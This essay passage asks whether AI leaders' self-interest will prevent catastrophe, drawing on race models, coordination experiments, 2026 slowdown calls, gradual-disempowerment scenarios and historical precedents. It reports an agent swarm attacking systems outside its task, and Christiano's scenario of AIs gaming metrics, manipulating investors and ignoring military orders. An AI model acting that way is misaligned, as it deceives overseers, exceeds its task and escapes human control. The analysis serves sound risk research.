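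If every team's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. The leading team can see how far behind the runner-up is. If the leader took full precautions, a close runner-up could overtake it by taking slightly fewer, so the leader lowers its own safety level until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. That safety level equals the lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the winner's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

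Competition pushes teams to take fewer precautions, and a team may win because it took too few. This is a problem for Anna Salamon's hope that only the winning team needs to get AI right.

Adding teams doesn't always have the same effect on the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams make a disaster less likely, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

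The model has only one round, so a team cannot respond when it sees another slow down. That omission matters a lot for premise 5.

### When stopping depends on the rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and try to explain why coordination is hard.

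In one model, two firms each decide when to permanently stop developing their technology. A firm earns more if its technology is better and less if its rival's is better, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. When the risk is small compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is large enough, it wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

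If each firm can immediately see the other stop, rational firms never go beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will prefer to stop too, since it no longer has to keep up. But if firms find out only after a delay, a firm that stops falls behind for a while, and it can be rational for both to continue until disaster strikes.

This is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, so they can judge when a risk might be worth taking. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether their rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop themselves. An inspector who could confirm that a company had paused, without revealing how good its unreleased models were, might avoid much of the harm that Armstrong and colleagues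 found. In practice, it would be difficult to confirm the pause without learning something about the models.

Whether rivals stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that each suspect the other may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster news about a rival can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

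Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to what AI companies now propose. In it, firms can slow down and speed up again, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no risk as long as the most capable system stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level the risk grows, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

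Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 6% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half that speed. Keeping level with safety would give the firms 3% growth and no risk. If racing carried a constant yearly risk of disaster above 3%, slowing down would be worth more to both. But they might still race. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. At medium levels, racing and slowing down are both stable, so the firms could be stuck in a race they would both prefer to leave. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

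The firms in this model care only about profit, and they would slow down more readily if their owners also feared dying. That gives the self-interest argument some support, but the model has only two firms, and they can see each other's progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until release, slowing down becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Real AI companies use models internally before releasing them.

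### Whether states could agree

A similar argument applies to countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two rival states would benefit from pausing superintelligence development. A state that races takes a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses takes none but is less likely to win.

Whether rival states race depends mostly on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. Roussel and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

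On this scale, a developer in the first worked game scores only 0.25, because death is 0.2 worse for them than losing and victory is 0.8 better. They would need to fear catastrophe far more, or losing far less, before a mutual pause made sense.

The result is different when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leading state should then pause whatever its rival does. But if it pauses, the weaker state can raise its own chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which is enough to make it race. The leading state could therefore slow down out of self-interest and still not prevent a catastrophe.

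Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because concern about AI has grown. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. A poll of the public is weak evidence of how much a president fears a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders also respond to domestic politics, where the next election may matter more than the country's long-term interest.

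### Two experiments on collective loss

These models assume that people respond rationally to their incentives. Experiments that use real money to imitate climate negotiations provide some evidence about whether groups avoid a loss that nobody wants.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could anonymously pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, everyone had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

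| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Kept by a player who pays a fair share and whose group succeeds | Average kept by a player who pays nothing and whose group fails | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups had no selfish reason to succeed, so their failure is what self-interest predicts. The results at a 90% risk are more worrying, because half of the groups failed even though each player stood to keep five times as much if the group succeeded. Most of the failed groups got close to the target, so the players were clearly trying, but they didn't manage to divide up the burden in time.

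In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether it matters that people don't know where the danger begins. Students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten cheap chips, which cost 10 cents each, and up to ten expensive ones, which cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Players could propose a target and make pledges before choosing, but the pledges weren't binding.

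Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated well enough to avoid the loss, even when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is 150 and the group is one chip short, an expensive chip costs you €1 and saves you €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range makes the loss only one percentage point less likely. That is worth 15 cents to you, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so you lose 80 cents by contributing it. The ten players together would gain €2 from the same chip.

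Developers of advanced AI don't know how capable a system would have to be to escape human control, so each can tell itself that one more step probably won't cause the catastrophe. Better tests of where the danger begins might therefore encourage cooperation more than further proof of how terrible the catastrophe would be.

Still, students playing for a few euros can't show what presidents would do to save their own lives. States can spy on, inspect and punish each other, and they can negotiate for years. Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose their contributions only once, so they could not respond when somebody else held back. On the other hand, leaders have to satisfy voters and shareholders who may want them to give up less than their rivals do. Nobody in the experiments gained power over the others by contributing less, so in that respect cooperation was easier than it would be in an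 AI race.

The experiments can show cause and effect within the game because the researchers changed one thing at a time. A shared wish to avoid a loss was sometimes enough to prevent it and sometimes not. It would be odd to assume that such a wish must be enough for states when it isn't always enough for six students with ten chances to get it right.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In the first worked game, a developer who slows down alone sees its payoff fall from 0.45 to 0.24, so a company that thinks it is in such a game has no selfish reason to keep such a promise. But slowing down alone would also cut the risk for everyone from 25% to 15%. Critics of the decision can therefore agree that pausing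 would have hurt Anthropic a lot and still say that it should have kept the promise.

In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

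His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second needs government support, partly because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

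The first step is well chosen if the models are right, because outsiders with that access could tell whether a company was keeping its word. It is also a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than a pause would be. Amodei offered to accept outside monitoring even if no other company did, but he made slowing down depend largely on others.

Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support within days, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. If these leaders were sincere, most of the people who would have to slow down wanted to.

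Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race to the bottom, but is suspicious of his call for a slowdown because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is in front. Roussel and colleagues' model also predicts that the leader will be the first to favour a pause, even if its fear is sincere, so the call coming from the leader is weak evidence of its motive.

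President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

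These remarks contain two separate reasons to race. If whoever wins with AI wins everything, losing is worth very little, as in the first game. If the warnings are exaggerated, the risk is too low to justify slowing down in any case, and premise 4 would fail. It is hard to say which reason matters more to Trump. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, mainly emphasizes competition with China and considers major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

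Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that sets out four layers of checks on the companies, among them reviews by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it created no legally binding rules. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

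### Failure or the beginning of cooperation?

The events of 2026 fit the view that self-interest is failing as a safeguard. Several of the most powerful people in the industry said publicly that they wanted to slow down, but the accord they signed set no limit on how fast they could develop AI. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent. Basu also reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

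But the same events could be the start of cooperation. If each rival would stop provided the others did, they need a way to learn this about each other, and public statements are an easy first step. Audits would then make it easier to check whether anyone was cheating. In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

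In that November essay, Amodei proposes a law with limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He also describes how competition can encourage caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that attract staff or customers without slowing a company down much. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because the company would lose its lead.

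Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So he regards losing to certain rivals as close to intolerable. In the first game, where losing is worth only 0.2, a developer does better by hurrying even if the rival is certain to go slowly, so being able to check that the rival is going slowly is not enough to make the developer slow down. A developer who dreads losing that much needs another reason to slow down, such as an enforceable penalty for hurrying or a much greater danger than the one in that game.

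The more optimistic reading is plausible, but so far it rests on talk, inspections and promises. It would be much stronger if a company held back a finished model because a competitor had verifiably done the same. None of the six signatories has announced such a delay.

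## Can a harmful automated future arrive without anyone choosing it?

Fear of a catastrophe can influence a company's decision to hold back a finished model. If control passes to machines gradually, there may be no such decision to influence. Premise 6 would then fail, even if the elites dreaded the result and would gladly cooperate to avoid it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their causes, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional. Such a loss involves many agents and has no single defining event.

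### A company that automates itself

Imagine a maker of water pumps with sales of $1 billion a year, a profit of $50 million and several rivals of about the same size. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The company automates purchasing first. Software finds suppliers and negotiates prices, which saves $20 million a year. At first the human buyers use it as an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. So the first buyers laid off lose their jobs to colleagues who use the software well. This looks like the effect of any other new office technology, but the company later finds that it doesn't need those colleagues either.

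Management comes next. Software schedules the factories, sets targets and settles most disputes between departments, saving another $40 million.

The board is more careful about strategy and approves an AI only as an adviser. In the first year the directors reject three in ten of its proposals, and a rival then makes money from some of the rejected ideas. By the fourth year they reject one in a hundred, because rivals act before the directors can finish checking its analysis. This saves a further $30 million. The AI now sets the company's strategy, although the board never voted for that.

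*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes the same process for a single user. Software that only gives advice gains real power as its user loses the habit of questioning it. A pre-launch test could show that no single answer would do much harm and still miss the danger, because the same answer can do more harm once the user has stopped checking.

By now the AI has redesigned the pumps, and it trades with the suppliers' AIs through thousands of contracts that change every hour. The directors can legally switch it off, but nobody in the company knows how to make pumps without it.

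Meanwhile the rivals have automated too, and competition has passed the savings on to customers as lower prices.

| What every company has automated | Yearly profit of a company that keeps up | Yearly profit of a company that alone goes back to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Purchasing | $50 million | $30 million |
| Purchasing and management | $50 million | −$10 million |
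| Purchasing, management and strategy | $50 million | −$40 million |

Each step raises profit at first, but once everybody has taken it, profit falls back to $50 million. Customers pay about 9% less for pumps, while the owners can no longer understand their company or afford to reverse the changes.

The owners' self-interest could have stopped the process early on. While the rivals had automated only purchasing, going back would have cost a company $20 million a year, two-fifths of its profit, but would not have ruined it. After the second step, a company that went back alone would run at a loss. But the owners had the least reason to worry when stopping was cheapest, because software that only negotiates steel prices didn't threaten them or anyone else.

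A less drastic precaution would have been to let people run a tenth of the business, so that the company kept the necessary skills. If that meant giving up a tenth of the savings, it would cost $2 million a year after the first step and $9 million, or 18% of the profit, after the third. The owner might gladly pay that if they foresaw the third step, but would probably call it waste if they saw only a purchasing tool.

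Competition prevents the company from going back, but it would probably have taken the same steps without rivals. A pump maker with no rivals would have kept all the savings and raised its profit to $140 million, and its directors would probably have approved each step because each one would have raised profit. It could afford to return to its old methods and a $50 million profit, if anyone still knew how to run the company that way. An agreement among rivals, which premise 5 requires, would therefore lower the cost of stopping, but nobody would have a reason to stop unless someone noticed where the steps were leading.

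### The production web

One pump maker that nobody understands is not a catastrophe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined what would happen if most of the economy were made up of companies like it.

In Critch's story, automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else. He calls the result a production web. It sells people many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. Their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies eventually use up things humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water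 and oxygen.

Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules boom, so the strict ones relax their rules or fall behind. In all three versions, competitive pressure to produce leads to extinction. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Similarly, if a worried shareholder sells the pump company, it continues on the same course under a new owner.

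Extinction is the least convincing part of the story. Readers of the post asked why AI executives loyal to their shareholders would let them run out of food and air. Critch replied that each board would already have told its AI to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down, and that the boards would have failed to agree with each other to end this practice. This explains how directors lose touch better than it explains why a loyal AI would carry on while its owners starved, so the story seems to need AIs that are at least somewhat disloyal.

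### Economy, culture and the state

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the general problem its usual name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), their view is that incentives could pull the economy, culture and states away from human preferences, each independently of the others.

People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they need people to take part. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it replaces human work and thought.

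Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. "The Intelligence Curse" describes what could happen to those who live by their wages if their work is automated. Gradual disempowerment also threatens the companies' owners, because they may delegate their decisions as the pump company's directors did.

People have always been the ones who invent and pass on ideas. Tom Davidson explains in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this has protected us because a culture has had to keep its members economically productive, and therefore alive. That limit disappears once AI can do all the work. If AIs wrote most of the stories and were most people's closest friends, an idea could spread widely even if it ruined the people who believed it.

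A state has less reason to listen to its citizens once AI provides its revenue and administration, as in the intelligence curse. Its parliament could keep meeting and voting on laws that no member had time to read.

Trouble in one system also makes the others harder to fix. Suppose a government wanted to force the pump company to employ human managers. The company could pay for lobbying and for very persuasive advertisements warning that water would become more expensive. The government would lose tax revenue, and voters who lived on payments from that revenue might oppose the law. The government could instead take over the companies, but people would then depend entirely on the state at a time when it needed them least.

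Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent and could plausibly end in extinction, because humans need a lot of resources to flourish. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar point against the hope that a much larger economy would easily support humans. An AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials leaves them with less to fall back on if they can't reach a bargain with it.

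Each link in this argument is plausible, but none has been measured. No society has automated all three systems, so nobody knows how strongly trouble in one would spread to the others.

### Would anyone notice?

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an earlier account of slow loss of control, and the best explanation of why elites might miss it. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is good at goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true.

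At first the measured goal and the real one mostly agree. Later, as AI gets better at meeting the measured goal, doing so no longer achieves the real one. Police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The pump company's directors would see excellent figures for profit and customer satisfaction, and the AI that produced the figures would also explain them.

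Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people would vaguely sense it, but intellectual elites would be unsure, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the AI systems' behaviour would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

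In the second half of his account, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well only while doing so helps them. One day military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The leaders would know they had lost control, but it would be too late to decide anything.

### The silent consensus

Even elites who see where events are leading may not resist if they think resistance is useless. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, described this attitude in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governing bodies. He calls this acceptance the silent consensus. He said it exists "because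 people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think the outcome is good. They therefore differ from people who want AI to rule.

Ball did not explain how this belief affects behaviour, but it should weaken the self-interested reason to act, even for someone who is very afraid. Suppose an executive would pay $10 million to prevent a lasting loss of human control, and speaking out would cost them $50,000 in pay. If they think speaking out has a 1% chance of preventing the loss, it is worth $100,000 to them, so self-interest favours doing it. At 0.1% it is worth only $10,000, so self-interest favours keeping quiet. If they think the loss is inevitable, speaking out is worth nothing to them.

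The belief that the process is unstoppable can also be self-fulfilling. If a hundred executives could stop it together but all hold this belief, none of them objects, and the result seems to prove them right. They may instead try to end up on the winning side by staying at the leading company or buying its shares.

People can also fail to resist because they think they are in charge. An executive who is sure they can stop later has little reason to stop now. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* quotes a comment that people close to AI development are "partially deluding themselves" about how much control they individually have over it.

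Ball himself said he despises the silent consensus. As evidence against it, he argued that if its adherents had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That suggests they were wrong about the speed of change, though they could still be right about its direction. Ball admitted he might be wrong too. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he said, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

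His description of the industry is one well-placed person's impression and isn't based on a survey. But critics outside the industry have noticed the same thinking. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

In November, Ball (2026) published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. He expects one urgent problem after another, such as the security flaws that AI is now finding in core internet software, and thinks that much AI policy will be made "amid this clamor". If so, the people with the authority to decide where society is heading may be too busy with emergencies to discuss it. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* lists the principle that human institutions should keep primacy in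 directing world affairs, but somebody has to apply that principle to the small steps.

### Obedient AI and its owners

If the pump company's AI is truly obedient, the directors can ask it what it is doing and how they could undo it, and get an honest answer in plain words. This would solve half of their problem, because they would understand their company again. But the AI might truthfully tell them that going back alone would turn a $50 million profit into a $40 million loss.

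The argument that owners of obedient AI will keep control depends on three assumptions. The AI must pursue what the owners want and not just what they measure, the owners must keep consulting it, and they must be able to reach agreements with their rivals when its answers are unwelcome. Obedient AI could help with the last of these by negotiating and monitoring the agreements.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. People already live like this to some extent, since they can turn on a light without controlling the engineers who run the electricity grid. This arrangement works as long as something reliably protects what people care about. The engineers at least have a reason to keep the grid running, because they need electricity too.

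Even if the reply is right, it shows only that the owners are protected. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* points out that if AI remains a tool, the alignment problem moves from the machines to the people who control them. Everyone else then depends on how much those people care about them, and some elites may gain while others lose.

Ownership hasn't always kept people in power either. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. This is good evidence that elites can lose power gradually without choosing to, but poor evidence that the result would be catastrophic, because the power went to other humans and many aristocrats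 stayed comfortable.

### Time to notice and correct

Gradual harm should be easier to correct than a sudden takeover, because people can see it happening and change course. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, uses this argument to answer the worry that AIs may come to control much of the economy. It predicts that political remedies will work because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

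*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A recession, a war or a public backlash could interrupt it, and any long interruption would give people time to relearn what they had delegated.

But time helps only if people notice the harm while they can still reverse it. For the pump company, that means before its rivals have automated management. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to fix the underlying problem. He also said on AXRP in 2021 that the changes would eventually become impossible to roll back, because humans would have no other options, the AI systems could stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AIs, would not want the changes undone.

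Voting is the strongest protection here, since elections regularly require a decision even when nothing dramatic has happened. But it works only if governments can enforce the laws voters want. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, institutions can protect a weak party by penalizing the strong one for conflict, as long as the penalty stays large compared with what the AI can produce. A $1 billion fine would deter a company that stood to gain $100 million by breaking a law, but not one that stood to gain $10 billion.

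### Competition for trust

Competition could also favour companies that people understand. Customers may pay more for a pump from a company whose managers can explain breakdowns, and lenders and insurers may prefer that company too.

In the example, a company that used people for everything would have to charge about 10% more than its automated rivals to earn the usual $50 million, and few customers would pay that. But a company that let people run a tenth of the business would need to charge only about 1% more. That seems achievable, and it would preserve some of the skills needed to go back to using people, although going back would still be expensive.

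For this to work, customers must be able to tell real human supervision from a convincing imitation, which is hard if AI is better at persuading people than at informing them. Enough customers must also care. In Critch's production web, most buyers are other automated companies, which have no reason to pay extra for a supplier that humans understand. A town buying pumps for its water supply does have a reason, and could require human supervision in the contract if it hasn't already automated its purchasing.

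## What happened when leaders' own interests were at stake before?

The pump company and the racing developers are invented, but real leaders have also faced dangers that threatened them along with everyone else. Luke Muehlhauser asked for historical comparisons of this kind in 2013. Four questions make the cases easier to compare:

- Did the decision-makers share the harm?
- Could they see it coming?
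- How many of them had to cooperate?
- What did restraint cost them?

If the self-interest argument is right, leaders should have held back whenever they could see that the harm would affect them too. If they held back mainly when they gave up little by doing so, or when only a few had to agree, then fear for themselves explains less of their restraint than the argument implies.

### The ozone layer

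Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat to health, but it then opposed further limits until 1986. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why the company changed its position.

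DuPont's executives probably had little reason to act out of fear for themselves. A thinner ozone layer would have raised their risk of skin cancer, but only slightly and years later. The evidence was also uncertain. In the early 1980s, reports by the US National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, down from earlier estimates of 10–15%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. A reasonable person might have done the same. But the company also had a commercial reason. In a position statement, DuPont (1986) complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives needed to bring substitutes to market.

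In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, and that September the company publicly supported limits on world production.

By then DuPont had little to lose. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, according to Smith (1998), and they had not been very profitable since Americans stopped using them in most spray cans. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the engineering skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while the old chemicals were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

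If customers bought only half as much of a substitute at five times the price, revenue would be two and a half times as large, and so would profit if the margin stayed the same. Customers could afford the increase because the refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Falkner (2005) calls the protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, which later revisions transformed. DuPont came to support controls hesitantly. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that "there is no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". In early 1988 DuPont rejected a request from US senators to stop production.

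Within weeks, after scientists reported ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. An environmental lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all." The most promising substitute still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the newspaper's *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995 and said governments and customers had asked it to.

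The treaty worked. According to a case study from the business school INSEAD (2026), DuPont's decision sped up the industry's transformation and eventually helped the ozone layer to heal. To make that decision, the executives needed better evidence, a threat of strict regulation at home and a product that would sell once the old one was gone, but they did not need to fear for their own health. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

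An AI company might join such a coalition if it had a safe design ready to sell and rivals were undercutting it with dangerous ones. It would not have that reason to join if its only alternative to selling a dangerous system were to sell nothing. Governments also had 13 years between the first warning about the ozone layer and the treaty, and a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs.

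### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is the best historical evidence for the self-interest argument. Once both superpowers had large arsenals, their leaders knew that a nuclear war would probably destroy their countries and might well kill them too. Everyone knew from Hiroshima what the weapons did. Only a few governments had them, and on most days those governments gave up nothing by holding back.

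Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, though. The United States did not use the bomb between the end of World War II and 1949, when no other country had one, or later against North Vietnam, which never had one. Moral revulsion and concern about world opinion probably played a part. A purely selfish leader would have cared about these only as far as they affected his or her own position.

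During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him between one in three and even. He didn't want a war, and he worked hard to find a way out. But if Sorensen's account is accurate, he accepted a risk of war as high as many of the risk thresholds calculated earlier, even though he wasn't hoping to gain a longer life by doing so.

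The same crisis produced a danger that neither leader knew about. On 27 October American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, its exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it.

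On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. His superiors might well have reached the same conclusion if he had reported an attack, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war.

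In both incidents the leaders strongly feared war, but they could not reach a submarine that was out of radio contact or correct a faulty satellite. Leaders' self-interest protects people only to the extent that leaders control what happens. Arkhipov and Petrov also feared nuclear war, and that may be why they hesitated. The incidents are therefore somewhat reassuring about decisions made by humans, but less so about systems that act without a human.

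The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a closer precedent for a choice about extinction. Some of its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their calculations persuaded them that it couldn't, and they tested the bomb in July 1945. In *Elites and AI*, Jonah Sinick says that, as far as anyone knows, they dismissed the question without much double-checking. Readers replied that the calculations had settled the matter before the test, although the formal report dates from August 1946, more than a year after it.

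The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, denied that there was ever such a probability. If Compton did hold that standard, the 10% that Evan Hubinger gave as a minimum for AI is more than 30,000 times his limit. But a strict limit was much easier for the physicists to keep, because they could calculate from well-understood physics that the risk was far below it. AI developers have no comparable calculation.

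### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, a decision that Bill Joy later cited as a hopeful example. The military gave up little that it wanted to use, because biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

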